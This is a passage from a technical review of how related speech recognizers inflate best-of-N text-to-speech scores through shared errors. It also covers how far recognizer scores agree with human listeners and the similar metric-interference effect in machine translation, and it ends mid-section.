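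Gao and colleagues therefore ran each candidate several times, chose the best candidate using some of the runs, and scored it on another. In one experiment with 16 candidates, the usual oracle gained 10.2 percentage points, while this held-out oracle gained only 0.9. The held-out figure is a lower bound because choosing from three runs per candidate is noisy. With more runs on a different benchmark, they estimated that 24% to 66% of the measured headroom was real, depending on the model. When they made the candidate movements differ more, 67% to 95% of the gain remained even with three runs, so the method finds headroom where it exists.

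In speech, running the same recognizer again would reveal little, because it usually gives nearly the same transcript each time. The closest equivalent is to choose with one recognizer and score with an unrelated one, as in the cross-family pairs in Yu and Kang's table.

No verifier in that table recovers more than 27.1% of the headroom. If all the headroom were real, the verifiers would be missing almost three quarters of the available improvement. But if much of it comes from the evaluator's own mistakes, an independent verifier cannot recover that part, and doing so would not be a real improvement.

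## Why would a recognizer agree with its relatives?

If part of the headroom comes from the evaluator's mistakes, a verifier can capture that part only by making the same mistakes on the same recordings. Related recognizers might make the same mistakes because they have similar designs, were trained on the same transcripts, or share some weights.

In the "stile" example, a verifier could recover all the headroom if it and the evaluator reacted to the same small detail of the sound and so misspelled the same two recordings.

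Only mistakes that vary from one candidate to the next can create a same-family advantage. Mishearing "Phoebe" in every candidate adds an error to every score, so it cannot change which candidate the verifier keeps.

### How shared mistakes become extra credit

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let t be a candidate's true error, as a perfect listener would judge it, and let s² be the variance of t across the candidates for a sentence. The verifier's score is V = t + v and the evaluator's score is E = t + e, where v and e are the recognizers' own mistakes. The covariance of these mistakes, Cov(e, v), is positive if the recognizers tend to be too harsh on the same candidates and zero if their mistakes are unrelated.

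If all these quantities follow a normal distribution and the noise is unrelated to t, the gain from selection takes three steps to work out:

1. The verifier keeps the candidate with the lowest V. On average, the lowest of N scores lies c(N) standard deviations below the mean, where c is 0.846 for three candidates, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten.
2. A candidate with a low V also tends to have a low E. For each point that V falls, E falls on average by Cov(E, V) / Var(V).
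3. Multiplying the two gives an average fall in E of c(N) · Cov(E, V) / sd(V), where sd(V) is the standard deviation of the verifier's scores. Since both scores contain t, Cov(E, V) equals s² + Cov(e, v).

The results are:

Measured gain = c(N) · (s² + Cov(e, v)) / sd(V)

True gain = c(N) · s² / sd(V)

The two gains differ only in the covariance term, which raises the reported score without improving the speech. Noise in the verifier's scores increases sd(V), which lowers both gains.

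In this example, two verifiers have three candidates per sentence, and s² = 1. Verifier A is noisy but shares many mistakes with the evaluator, while verifier B is more accurate and shares none.

| Verifier | Noise variance | Covariance with the evaluator's noise | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

B selects better speech, but A appears to be better by more than half. The order would reverse even if A's errors had a much smaller covariance with the evaluator's. A covariance of 0.18 would make A and B appear equal, and anything higher would put A ahead. If the evaluator's noise has a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.18 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.15.

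This illustration is not fitted to Yu and Kang's data. Real word error rates are far from normally distributed, because most transcripts are perfect and a few are terrible.

In this model, recovery equals the correlation between the verifier's and the evaluator's scores, because it is the measured gain divided by c(N) · sd(E), the gain of an oracle that chooses by E itself. On that reading, the recoveries of 0% to 27% in Yu and Kang's experiment mean that verifiers and evaluators agree only weakly about which candidate for a sentence is best. The correlation cannot show whether that agreement comes from the speech itself or from mistakes they share.

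Adding more candidates doesn't remove the problem. Both gains grow in proportion to c(N), so A's measured lead over B is 1.8 times as large with ten candidates as with three. The contrast between distil-v3 and w2v2-base doubled over the same range, which fits the model but is too uncertain to confirm it.

The model's assumption that a recognizer's noise is unrelated to the quality of the speech is especially doubtful. Some recognizers output the intended word when a speaker mispronounces it, so they miss errors exactly where the speech is bad.

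In *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026), several recognizers transcribed recordings of people learning English, and a language model used the transcripts to help find mispronunciations. The small wav2vec 2.0 model had the highest word error rate, at 16.4% against 6.4% for Whisper large, yet its transcripts led to the best detection of mispronounced words. The paper's explanation is that stronger recognizers correct the speaker's errors. If a verifier and an evaluator both correct errors in this way, they can agree on a perfect score for a recording that a listener would reject.

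### Whose transcripts did each recognizer learn from?

A model's name doesn't reliably show which models it is related to, because models with different names can learn from the same material and models with the same name can have different teachers. Yu and Kang don't give the full names of their wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, so the table describes the public versions that fit the labels they use.

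| Recognizer | Role | Origin of the encoder | Transcripts it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| distil-v3 | Verifier | Copy of Whisper large-v3's | Whisper large-v3's |
| distil-sm | Verifier | Copy of Whisper small.en's | Whisper large-v2's |
| w2v2-base | Verifier | Trained on LibriSpeech audio | LibriSpeech's |
| Whisper large-v3 | Evaluator | Its own training | Weak labels and Whisper large-v2's |
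| Large wav2vec 2.0 | Evaluator | Trained on Libri-Light audio | LibriSpeech's |
| Large HuBERT | Evaluator | Trained on Libri-Light audio | LibriSpeech's |

The closest pair is distil-v3 and Whisper large-v3. They share an encoder, and according to Hugging Face's model card, distil-v3 also began training with some of large-v3's decoder layers. The decoder produces the text piece by piece, using what it has already produced as context.

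The student, Distil-Whisper, learns from the finished transcripts of its teacher, Whisper. Gandhi and colleagues explain that it also learns to reproduce the probabilities Whisper assigned to every possible next piece of text. If Whisper gave "stile" and "style" similar probabilities, the student can learn that as well as the final choice. Close agreement is also useful because Distil-Whisper can draft text for Whisper to check, which makes transcription faster.

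Gandhi and colleagues removed some of the teacher's mistakes. They compared each Whisper transcript with the one supplied with the audio and discarded the example if the WER was above a threshold. This filter catches invented passages and badly garbled sentences, but a transcript with one wrong word can pass.

The verifier distil-sm is less directly related to the evaluator, but both were trained on large-v2's transcripts. Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3* lists 1 million hours of weakly labeled audio, meaning audio with transcripts of uneven quality, and 4 million hours transcribed by large-v2. Distil-sm still recovered none of the headroom under that evaluator. Sharing a source of transcripts is apparently not enough to produce a large advantage, at least for a small verifier.

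The other two families are harder to tell apart. Two public models, Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h-Lv60* and *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h-Lv60 + Self-Training*, fit Yu and Kang's label for their large wav2vec 2.0 evaluator. Both were trained on Libri-Light and 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The second also used self-training, which adds a recognizer's own transcripts to the training data.

The likely HuBERT evaluator, Facebook's *Hubert-Large-Finetuned*, was trained on data from the same two sources. According to PyTorch's documentation, its large versions of both families, *WAV2VEC2_ASR_LARGE_LV60K_960H* and *HUBERT_ASR_LARGE*, were trained first on 60,000 hours of Libri-Light audio without transcripts and then on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech.

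Even these two sources overlap. Hsu and colleagues note that LibriSpeech and Libri-Light both come from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read out-of-copyright books. The two evaluators also produce text in nearly the same way. In the setups that Baevski and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues describe, the models output individual letters and have no decoder like Whisper's.

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have separate weights and differ mainly in the first stage of training. In that stage, wav2vec 2.0 has to pick out the correct piece of hidden audio from a set of wrong ones, while HuBERT has to predict which group of similar sounds the hidden piece belongs to. Yu and Kang's three families are therefore closer to two independent ones, and agreement between the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT evaluators is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and Whisper.

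LibriSpeech also connects the two lineages. Distil-Whisper's training audio includes the same 960 hours, but with Whisper's transcripts in place of the originals. All three verifiers had been trained on audiobook speech before they were used to choose between readings of LibriSpeech sentences.

### Do similar encoders explain the advantage?

If two recognizers' encoders represent speech in similar ways, the recognizers might confuse the same sounds and so agree about which recordings are good. To test this possible mechanism, Yu and Kang ran 500 F5-TTS recordings through six recognizers and measured how similar the encoders' representations were, using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA).

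An encoder turns a recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each short stretch of sound. Yu and Kang averaged the vectors from the last layer to get a single vector per recording. CKA measures how much recordings that are close together in one encoder are also close together in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly scaling either set of vectors doesn't change it (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025).

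In the form given by *System identification of neural systems* (2023), the formula is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables with one row per recording and one column for each number in the vector, with each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two encoders' vectors can have different lengths, so CKA can compare a small recognizer with a large one.

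The scores formed clear groups. Whisper and Distil-Whisper encoders scored about 0.98 with one another, and the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders scored 0.55 to 0.67. Between the groups, wav2vec 2.0 scored only 0.05 to 0.15 with Whisper, but HuBERT scored about 0.4 with every Whisper model. Yu and Kang describe the similarity between the groups as near zero, which is accurate for wav2vec 2.0 but not for HuBERT.

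Yu and Kang then asked whether evaluators with similar encoders also agree about verifiers. In a pilot with 500 sentences, four evaluators scored the recordings selected in 13 best-of-N settings. For each of the six pairs of evaluators, they calculated the correlation r between the two evaluators' 13 WERs. A value near +1 means that settings with a low WER under one evaluator also had a low WER under the other.

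| Pair of evaluators | CKA | Correlation of their error rates (r) |
|---|---|---|
| distil-sm and Whisper medium | 0.978 | −0.52 |
| Large wav2vec 2.0 and large HuBERT | 0.55 | +0.94 |

The pair with almost identical representations disagreed, and the pair with only moderately similar ones agreed almost perfectly. Yu and Kang conclude that similar representations are not the main explanation for the family effect.

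Six pairs are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation between CKA and r is −0.36 over all six, but Yu and Kang point out that it changes to +0.32 without the pair of distil-sm and Whisper medium. Each evaluator appears in three pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Even if they were, a correlation of −0.36 from six points would be compatible with true values from about −0.9 to +0.6.

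The pair that drives the result has another problem. As well as being one of the evaluators, distil-sm was one of the verifiers. When it scores its own selections, it is the oracle, so it gives them the lowest WER it could have given to any choice from those candidates. Whisper medium has no reason to score them equally well. Invented numbers show what this can do:

| Verifier | WER under distil-sm | WER under Whisper medium |
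|---|---|---|
| distil-sm | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| w2v2-base | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| distil-v3 | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Both evaluators score distil-v3 slightly above w2v2-base, but the correlation over all three rows is −0.80 because distil-sm scores its own choices so highly. The real value of −0.52 may have the same cause. If so, it shows that a model favors its own selections, but gives little evidence of how it scores its relatives' selections.

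CKA is also poorly suited to finding shared mistakes. Averaging over a whole recording hides most of the effect of a single misheard word, and the comparison leaves out Whisper's decoder, which makes the final choice between "stile" and "style". CKA can also reflect a network's design more than its behavior. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) reports that CKA can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types, and *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that it grouped networks by architecture when they had learned the same task.

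Yu and Kang's figures allow a more direct test, which they did not report. They give each of the three verifiers a recovery under each of the three main evaluators, and CKA scores are available for all nine verifier-evaluator pairs. Whisper large-v3 was not among the six encoders, but distil-v3 can stand in for it because its encoder is an exact copy.

Over the nine pairs, the correlation between CKA and recovery is only 0.17, but one pair again has a very large influence. The encoders of distil-sm and Whisper large-v3 have a CKA of 0.98, yet distil-sm recovers 0.0% when Whisper large-v3 is the evaluator. Without this pair, the correlation is 0.76. If the pair's true recovery were 20%, which is within the margin of error, the correlation over all nine would be about 0.65. Similar representations could therefore still be part of the explanation.

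### Identity, teachers, data or spelling?

Yu and Kang suggest that the advantage comes from identity or lineage, and leave separating the two to later work. Identity in the strict sense means that the same recognizer makes the selections and scores them. This is a good explanation for the −0.52, but it cannot account for the ranking reversal, because no recognizer in the main error-rate tables scores its own selections.

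The best candidate explanation for distil-v3's advantage when Whisper large-v3 is the evaluator is that large-v3 was its teacher. This would also explain why distil-sm, which has a different encoder and a different teacher, did not benefit. However, the explanation is based on only one pair of models.

The greater accuracy of distil-v3 is a serious alternative explanation, because accurate models may share mistakes even if they have different origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher for pairs of accurate models. If speech recognizers behave the same way, a strong verifier would get an inflated score from any strong evaluator.

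Even models from competing companies can make very similar errors, so a different developer does not guarantee independent mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation may come from the questions, since a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

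The evidence for shared training data as an explanation is mixed. The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT evaluators learned from the same recordings and transcripts, and their error rates correlated at +0.94 in the pilot. That could mean they share mistakes, or that both are good at detecting bad speech. The verifier w2v2-base also learned from the LibriSpeech transcripts, so if shared data gave verifiers a large advantage, it should have beaten distil-v3 under HuBERT as well, but it never did.

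Spelling and formatting habits probably matter less than they seem to. Distil-Whisper learned from text in Whisper's style, while the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models could write only letters, spaces and apostrophes. But writing "25" for "twenty-five" usually adds the same error to every candidate, so the choice stays the same. A habit affects the choice only if it varies between candidates, for example if a short pause makes a recognizer write "any one" in one candidate and "anyone" in another. Yu and Kang's common normalization rules might not remove such cases.

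### An experiment to separate the explanations

Several public recognizers differ in the ways a better test requires. Each could be used to select from Yu and Kang's existing recordings, so the test would need no new speech.

| Explanation | Comparison | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identity | large-v3-turbo and distil-v3 as verifiers under Whisper large-v3 | large-v3-turbo recovers more |
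| Teacher and student | distil-v3 and distil-large-v2 under both of their teachers | Each student does better under its own teacher |
| Shared data | Two copies of a wav2vec 2.0 model, one trained on LibriSpeech transcripts and one on other transcripts | The LibriSpeech copy gains mainly under wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT |
| Spelling and formatting | The same transcripts under several sets of normalization rules, for choosing and for scoring | The advantage shrinks under stricter rules |
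| Strength | distil-v3 and an equally accurate recognizer with no link to Whisper | Both do equally well under Whisper |

The evaluator is large-v3, and the first comparison uses a very close relative of it as the verifier. Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* describes this relative as large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32 and some further training. Large-v3 itself would be useless as a verifier here because its recovery under its own scores is 100% by definition.

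The second comparison is the most informative. The verifier distil-large-v2 has the same architecture and 756 million parameters as distil-v3, but its weights and training transcripts come from Whisper large-v2. Their accuracy is also similar, with Gandhi and colleagues reporting average WERs of 10.1% for distil-large-v2 and 9.7% for distil-v3 on short recordings unlike those in the training data. If both teachers evaluated both students, subtracting the gap between the students under one teacher from the gap under the other would remove most of the effect of family, size and strength.

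If each student did clearly better when judged by its own teacher, that would be strong evidence that direct lineage matters more than belonging to the same family. The lack of a clear advantage would be harder to interpret, because large-v3 was trained on large-v2's transcripts and the two teachers may make many of the same mistakes. The students' training recipes also differ slightly, since Hugging Face trained distil-v3 to handle longer stretches of audio.

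The transcripts from the original experiment could already be used to estimate the effect of shared mistakes. In the model above, the scores of two recognizers with unrelated mistakes have a covariance of s² across the candidates for a sentence. A related pair has a covariance of s² + Cov(e, v), so subtracting the first covariance from the second leaves Cov(e, v), the part that comes from shared mistakes. The estimate would be too low if the supposedly unrelated recognizers also shared mistakes, as they might after training on the same audiobooks.

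## How far can a recognizer's score be trusted as a measure of the speech?

When a Whisper evaluator and a wav2vec 2.0 evaluator rank different verifiers highest, a third recognizer cannot settle which is right, because it also makes mistakes. Researchers have instead checked the scores by running the recognizer on human recordings of the same sentences, where a missed word is probably the recognizer's error, or by asking people to listen.

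### Words that recognizers miss in human speech

Borodin and colleagues ran OWSM, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on both human and synthetic recordings. OWSM, their evaluator, is an open model in the style of Whisper. They used 500 LibriSpeech sentences, 200 of them chosen for their many rare words, and 200 recordings from FLEURS. The table gives the share of words the recognizers missed in the human recordings.

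| Word frequency | Missed by OWSM, LibriSpeech | Missed by OWSM, FLEURS | Missed by all three, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare (less than once in 3 million words) | 32.9% | 66.7% | 21.6% |
| Rare | 8.9% | 27.0% | 4.3% |
| Medium | 4.7% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Common (at least once in about 30,000 words) | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Whisper missed 31.8% of the very rare LibriSpeech words and wav2vec 2.0 missed 30.3%, so OWSM is not unusually bad. For 54% of all the words that OWSM missed, at least one of the other two transcribed the word correctly from the same recording, so the audio for those words was probably clear enough.

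These mistakes also waste effort in best-of-N. Borodin and colleagues first planned to generate versions of a sentence until OWSM transcribed every word correctly. Most sentences passed by the second version. Of those that never passed, 69% to 80% contained a word that OWSM missed in every synthetic version and in the human recording. More attempts would probably not have helped, and OWSM's transcripts could not show whether the synthesizer was at fault.

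### Checking one recognizer against two others

Borodin and colleagues use a cross-check they call three-recognizer adjudication. It counts a word as missed only if all three recognizers miss it in every synthetic version. It excludes any word that none of the three gets right in the human recordings, because there is no evidence that any of them can transcribe it.

Two names from the F5-TTS recordings show how adjudication's verdicts can differ from OWSM's. The last three columns give the verdicts from OWSM alone, OWSM after dropping the words it missed in human speech, and adjudication.

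| Word | Right in the human recording | Usual transcripts of the synthetic versions (Whisper, wav2vec 2.0, OWSM) | OWSM alone | OWSM with words dropped | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | All three | Tessa, Tessa, tess | Error | Error | Correct |
| Veolan | Whisper only | violan, violan, tullyviolen | Error | Dropped | Error |

F5-TTS produced eight versions of each LibriSpeech sentence. OWSM missed 0.63% of the words in all eight, and adjudication lowered this to 0.22%.

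Adjudication was bound to reduce OWSM's error count somewhat, because it can remove errors but never add any. With eight versions, an error also has to survive 24 transcripts instead of eight. But pooling over versions doesn't fully explain the reduction, since adjudication also nearly halved the error in the one version that best-of-N would keep.

Only some of the remaining errors appear to be mispronunciations. Of the 23 for F5-TTS, 15 had transcripts that suggested a different pronunciation, such as "fuby" for "Phoebe". The other eight were mostly spelling variants and homophones, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". Counting only the 15 gives an error rate of 0.15%, about a quarter of OWSM's original figure.

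Rare words still seem to be a real weakness of the synthesizer. After adjudication, F5-TTS had errors on 10 of 298 very rare words and on none of 7,889 common ones. Asaria and colleagues had called rare words "a genuine limit" because only 2 of their 10 rare-word prompts gave a faithful recording within three attempts. They acknowledged that they had not measured how often their recognizer, Whisper, makes errors on human speech. Some of the eight failures may therefore be Whisper's transcription errors, but Borodin and colleagues cannot say how many because they did not rerun Asaria's system.

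The three recognizers are not fully independent judges. Two of them, wav2vec 2.0 and OWSM, were trained on LibriSpeech, and all three may fail on the same words. Borodin and colleagues had prepared a listening test covering the remaining errors and a sample of the removed ones, but had not run it when they published in October 2026.

### Dropping the difficult words

A simpler correction, which needs only one recognizer, is to drop words that OWSM misses even when a person says them, since an error on the synthetic version is then weak evidence of a fault in the speech. But this can also hide real synthesis errors, because names and archaic words are hard for synthesizers as well as for recognizers.

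Borodin and colleagues tested this correction with Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 as the judges. The two judges found an F5-TTS error in 3.9% of the LibriSpeech words that OWSM missed in human speech, but in only 0.2% of the words that OWSM got right. Dropping the words that OWSM missed therefore removes the ones that F5-TTS gets wrong most often, including "Veolan".

The correction also leaves false errors in place. OWSM transcribed "Tessa" correctly from the human recording, so the word stays in the test and OWSM's mistake on the synthetic version still counts against F5-TTS. Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 overturned 16 of the 30 such errors that they could check.

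The contrast between 3.9% and 0.2% may be exaggerated, because the words that OWSM misses are difficult for the judges too. In human speech, both judges got only 30% of these words right, compared with 99% of the other words. Still, the correction would be a poor choice for comparing verifiers because, although it would treat them all alike, it would remove many of the words on which choosing a better recording could make a difference.

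### Correct transcripts of wrong speech

Adjudication can also hide real errors, because it accepts a mispronounced word if even one recognizer guesses the right one from context.

Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News*, looked for reading errors that do not show up in a recognizer's transcript, focusing on expressions that have more than one reading. In a snooker report, the synthesizer read the score "13-11" as a range. It also read the name of the Il-76 aircraft as "Il negative seventy-six". The recognizer's transcripts looked correct in both cases.

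Luo and Wan selected 110 risky cases, and a reviewer listened to each recording before looking at the transcripts. The synthesizer, Xiaomi's MiMo, had misread 55. In 46 of these (84%), at least one recognizer setting still produced the right text. This rate is not an estimate for ordinary news, because Luo and Wan picked cases where they already suspected the problem.

Part of the problem is the written form. "13-11" is a correct way to write both the score and the range, so the transcript loses a difference that any listener would notice. The surrounding words can also hide a misreading. When Luo and Wan cut the critical words out of their sentences and transcribed them alone, 18 of the 46 misreadings became visible, but the full sentences and the clips had not always been transcribed with the same recognizer settings. In a cleaner comparison that used Qwen3-ASR for both, 19 of the misreadings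 were hidden in the full sentences, and 12 of those became visible in the clips.

They repeated the audit with a second synthesizer, CosyVoice, which misread 78 of the 110 cases. Two recognizers transcribed the recordings:

| Rule for accepting a recording as correct | Misreadings accepted, out of 78 |
|---|---|
| MiMo's recognizer writes the right text | 37 |
| Whisper small writes the right text | 36 |
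| Either of them does | 51 |
| Both of them do | 22 |

Adjudication passes a word if either recognizer accepts it, so each added recognizer gives a wrong word another chance to pass. Requiring both to accept it is stricter but still lets 22 misreadings through, somewhat more than the 17 or so expected if their errors were independent. Agreement among recognizers, even from different developers, therefore does not prove that the speech is correct.

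Recognizers differ greatly in how often they transcribe misread speech as the correct text. Across the 97 hidden misreadings from both synthesizers, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct text for 40 and Paraformer for only two. As evaluators, Qwen3-ASR would therefore have missed over 40% of these errors and Paraformer about 2%.

The same recognizer can also score speech too low overall. On a broader set of 200 cases, a listener judged that MiMo's synthesizer had read 88.9% of the critical expressions correctly, while MiMo's recognizer gave a score of 61.2%. When Luo and Wan spelled out the intended readings in the input text, the listener's figure rose by about six percentage points to 95.0%, and the recognizer's rose by about 17 to 78.3%.

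### Do listeners and recognizers agree?

A recognizer's transcript of clear speech usually contains more errors than a listener's. *ParsVoice* (2025) had two native speakers transcribe 90 synthetic Persian recordings without seeing the text. Their transcripts had a WER of 4.78%, against 10.40% for Google's recognizer.

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison in English, in an appendix to the January 2026 version of their paper. Ten graduate students transcribed recordings of human speakers and speech generated by MELLE, a text-to-speech system.

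| Speech | WER of the recognizer's transcripts | WER of the listeners' transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.61% | 1.09% |
| MELLE | 1.47% | 1.06% |

The synthetic speech scored 0.14 points better than the human speech with the recognizer, but only 0.03 points better with the listeners' transcripts. Yang and colleagues conclude that once WER is this low, lowering it further makes almost no difference to listeners. One system and ten raters are weak evidence for a general rule, but most of the gaps between Yu and Kang's two main verifiers are smaller than 0.14 points.

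With noisy speech the bias is in the opposite direction, and modern recognizers outperform people. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 listeners to transcribe clean recordings, noisy recordings, and noisy recordings processed by five speech enhancement programs. The table gives word accuracy in percent, which is 100 minus the WER.

| Speech | Listeners | Whisper large-v3-turbo | wav2vec 2.0 |
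|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 98.1 | 96.1 |
| Noisy | 85.6 | 94.1 | 70.2 |
| Noisy, after the best program | 81.2 | 91.4 | 81.1 |
| Noisy, after the worst program | 69.0 | 77.9 | 68.5 |

For the listeners, every program made the noisy speech harder to understand. Whisper's scores are far too high but put all seven conditions in the listeners' order, so by that measure too, every program made things worse. The wav2vec 2.0 scores are close to the listeners' on the processed speech but much too low on the unprocessed noisy speech, so by that measure four of the five programs helped.

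That doesn't make Whisper the right evaluator for F5-TTS, whose recordings lack this kind of noise. The differences between neighboring conditions in the listeners' ranking were also large, from 0.6 to 9.5 points. A distilled version of Whisper large-v3 already reversed the closest pair. De Oliveira and colleagues warn that a recognizer robust enough to ignore noise, or to fill gaps from context, can hide remaining flaws in the audio.

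### When WER puts the systems in the wrong order

Voice anonymizers alter a recording to hide the speaker's identity while keeping the words intelligible. Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *ASR Ensembling for Phoneme Intelligibility Evaluation of Speech Anonymizers*, played about 100 listeners single words processed by four anonymizers and had them choose which word of a pair, such as "back" and "bag", they had heard. The intelligibility score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, so guessing scores about zero.

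| Anonymizer | Intelligibility to listeners | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Codec | 85.2% | 5.90% |
| ASR-BN | 78.2% | 4.44% |
| McAdams | 72.2% | 9.96% |
| STTTS | 70.4% | 4.31% |

The anonymizer with the lowest WER was the hardest for listeners to understand, but the WERs were measured on LibriSpeech sentences and intelligibility on single words. A system may blur the difference between "back" and "bag" and still produce sentences that people understand easily, so the table does not prove that the recognizer misjudged the sentences.

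*SP-MCQA* (Tee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch with longer passages. Forty people listened to news paragraphs and answered questions about names, numbers and events. Of four TTS systems, FishSpeech had the lowest WER under Whisper large-v3, at 5.7%, but its listeners answered the fewest questions correctly, at 81.2%. CosyVoice 2 had a WER of 9.0% and the most correct answers, at 90.4%. FishSpeech tended to drop words in the middle of sentences, including parts of numbers and place names. Even a perfect recognizer would not remove the mismatch, because WER counts a missing "Alabama" the same as a missing "the".

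The correct ranking can also depend on the listener. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) tested a synthetic voice that adjusts vowel length to help second-language listeners tell similar words apart. The adjustment helped those listeners, but it did not improve Whisper's transcripts in the same way. Instead, slowing the whole recording lowered Whisper's error rate on the critical words.

Ménestrel and colleagues gave 12 recognizers the same word-choice test as the listeners, which removed the difference in material. When results were averaged within each of six conditions (the four anonymizers, ordinary synthetic speech and clean recordings), the recognizers' combined score explained about 98% of the variation in how well the listeners understood the speech. Across the 2,006 individual recordings, it explained only 40%, and single recognizers explained 12% to 24%. Disagreement among the listeners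 accounts for some of the shortfall, but by the study's estimate a perfect score could have explained about 81%.

A best-of-N verifier has to judge individual recordings, and these recognizers did much worse on those than on averages. Whole sentences give a recognizer more context than single words, so the figures may not apply to F5-TTS. But an evaluator that ranks systems almost as listeners do can still choose poorly among three recordings.

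## Does machine translation show the same effect?

The set-up in machine translation is similar. A system generates several translations, one automatic metric picks the best, and another scores the pick. Unlike Yu and Kang, translation researchers have also had people rate the results. The ranking changes with the metric, much as it does with the recognizer, and in several experiments metric scores improved but people saw no improvement.

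### Picking a translation without the right answer

Unlike a speech verifier, a metric that picks translations has no target text to check them against, because the correct translation is what the system is trying to produce. One solution is quality estimation, in which a metric scores each candidate against the source sentence alone. The system then keeps the highest-scoring one, which is the same best-of-N selection used in the speech experiments.

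The other common method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which compares the candidates with one another:

1. The system generates N candidate translations of a sentence.
2. The metric scores the first candidate as if one of the others were the correct translation.
3. It repeats this against all the other candidates, and a program averages the scores.
4. After every candidate has had its turn, the system keeps the one with the highest average.

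The winner is the candidate most like the rest. Suppose the three candidates are "The train is late", "The train is delayed" and "The train is cancelled". The first two are closest in meaning, so one of them wins. If two of the three had contained the mistake "cancelled", one of those would probably have won instead.

The method is also good at finding a metric's weaknesses. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used it to look for weaknesses in COMET, a neural network that scores translations. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023) warned of "metric honey pots", translations that score highly without necessarily being good, and called for a final human check.

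In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the general problem metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Normally, a metric M scores a translation h(x) of a source sentence x against a reference r, written M(x, h(x), r). Under interference, the score becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r), where M′ is the metric that influenced the translation and is either M itself or a related metric.

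### COMET and BLEURT change places

Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from the company Unbabel. They picked by MBR with COMET and with BLEURT, another neural metric. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by always taking the most probable next piece of text. These are the English-to-Chinese scores, with higher values better except for MetricX, a third neural metric, which estimates errors:

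| Picked by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | **43.23** |
| COMET | **88.38** | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | **74.33** | **1.29** | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT each score their own picks highest and the other's picks below greedy decoding. COMET's picks lead BLEURT's by 1.32 points under COMET but trail them by 1.78 under BLEURT. Pombal and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that when a COMET lead exceeds one point, people normally agree with it more than 90% of the time. Researchers using only one of the two metrics would have reported a clear winner. MetricX scores the two sets almost equally, much as HuBERT did with the two main speech verifiers.

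The metric chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, falls sharply for both sets of picks. The picks may be worse, or they may only use different words from the reference.

On the other three language pairs (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), all the neural metrics scored both sets of picks above greedy decoding, but they differed on which set ranked higher. For English to German, COMET gave its own picks 86.21 and BLEURT's 85.20, while BLEURT gave COMET's picks 72.86 and its own 74.26. The reversal therefore appears on all four pairs, but the drop below greedy decoding occurs only for English to Chinese. There, the drop nearly vanished with 50 candidates or a model ten times as large, but the reversal remained.

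In these results, the same metric is used to select translations and to score them, which doesn't happen in Yu and Kang's main tables. This resembles the oracle in the speech experiments, but MBR selection doesn't use the reference translation, which is used only for scoring. With BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, as the metric, the English-to-Chinese selections scored 44.34, slightly below the 44.46 for greedy decoding.

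*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), from Google, is a closer parallel to the speech study. It used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 candidate translations per sentence for 14 language pairs, and scored every metric's picks with every other metric. The table shows two quality-estimation metrics as verifiers and a metric related to each as evaluator, so no metric scores its own picks.

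| Picked by | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET-XXL (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 |
| MetricX-QE | **0.90** | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | **86.6** |

Machine translation clearly shows the same-family effect, which in the speech data depends on a few words. When MetricX is the evaluator, MetricX-QE, from the same family, gains more than four times as much over greedy decoding as CometKiwi does. When the evaluator is xCOMET, which belongs to the COMET family like CometKiwi, CometKiwi gains twice as much as MetricX-QE.

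### A different metric is not enough

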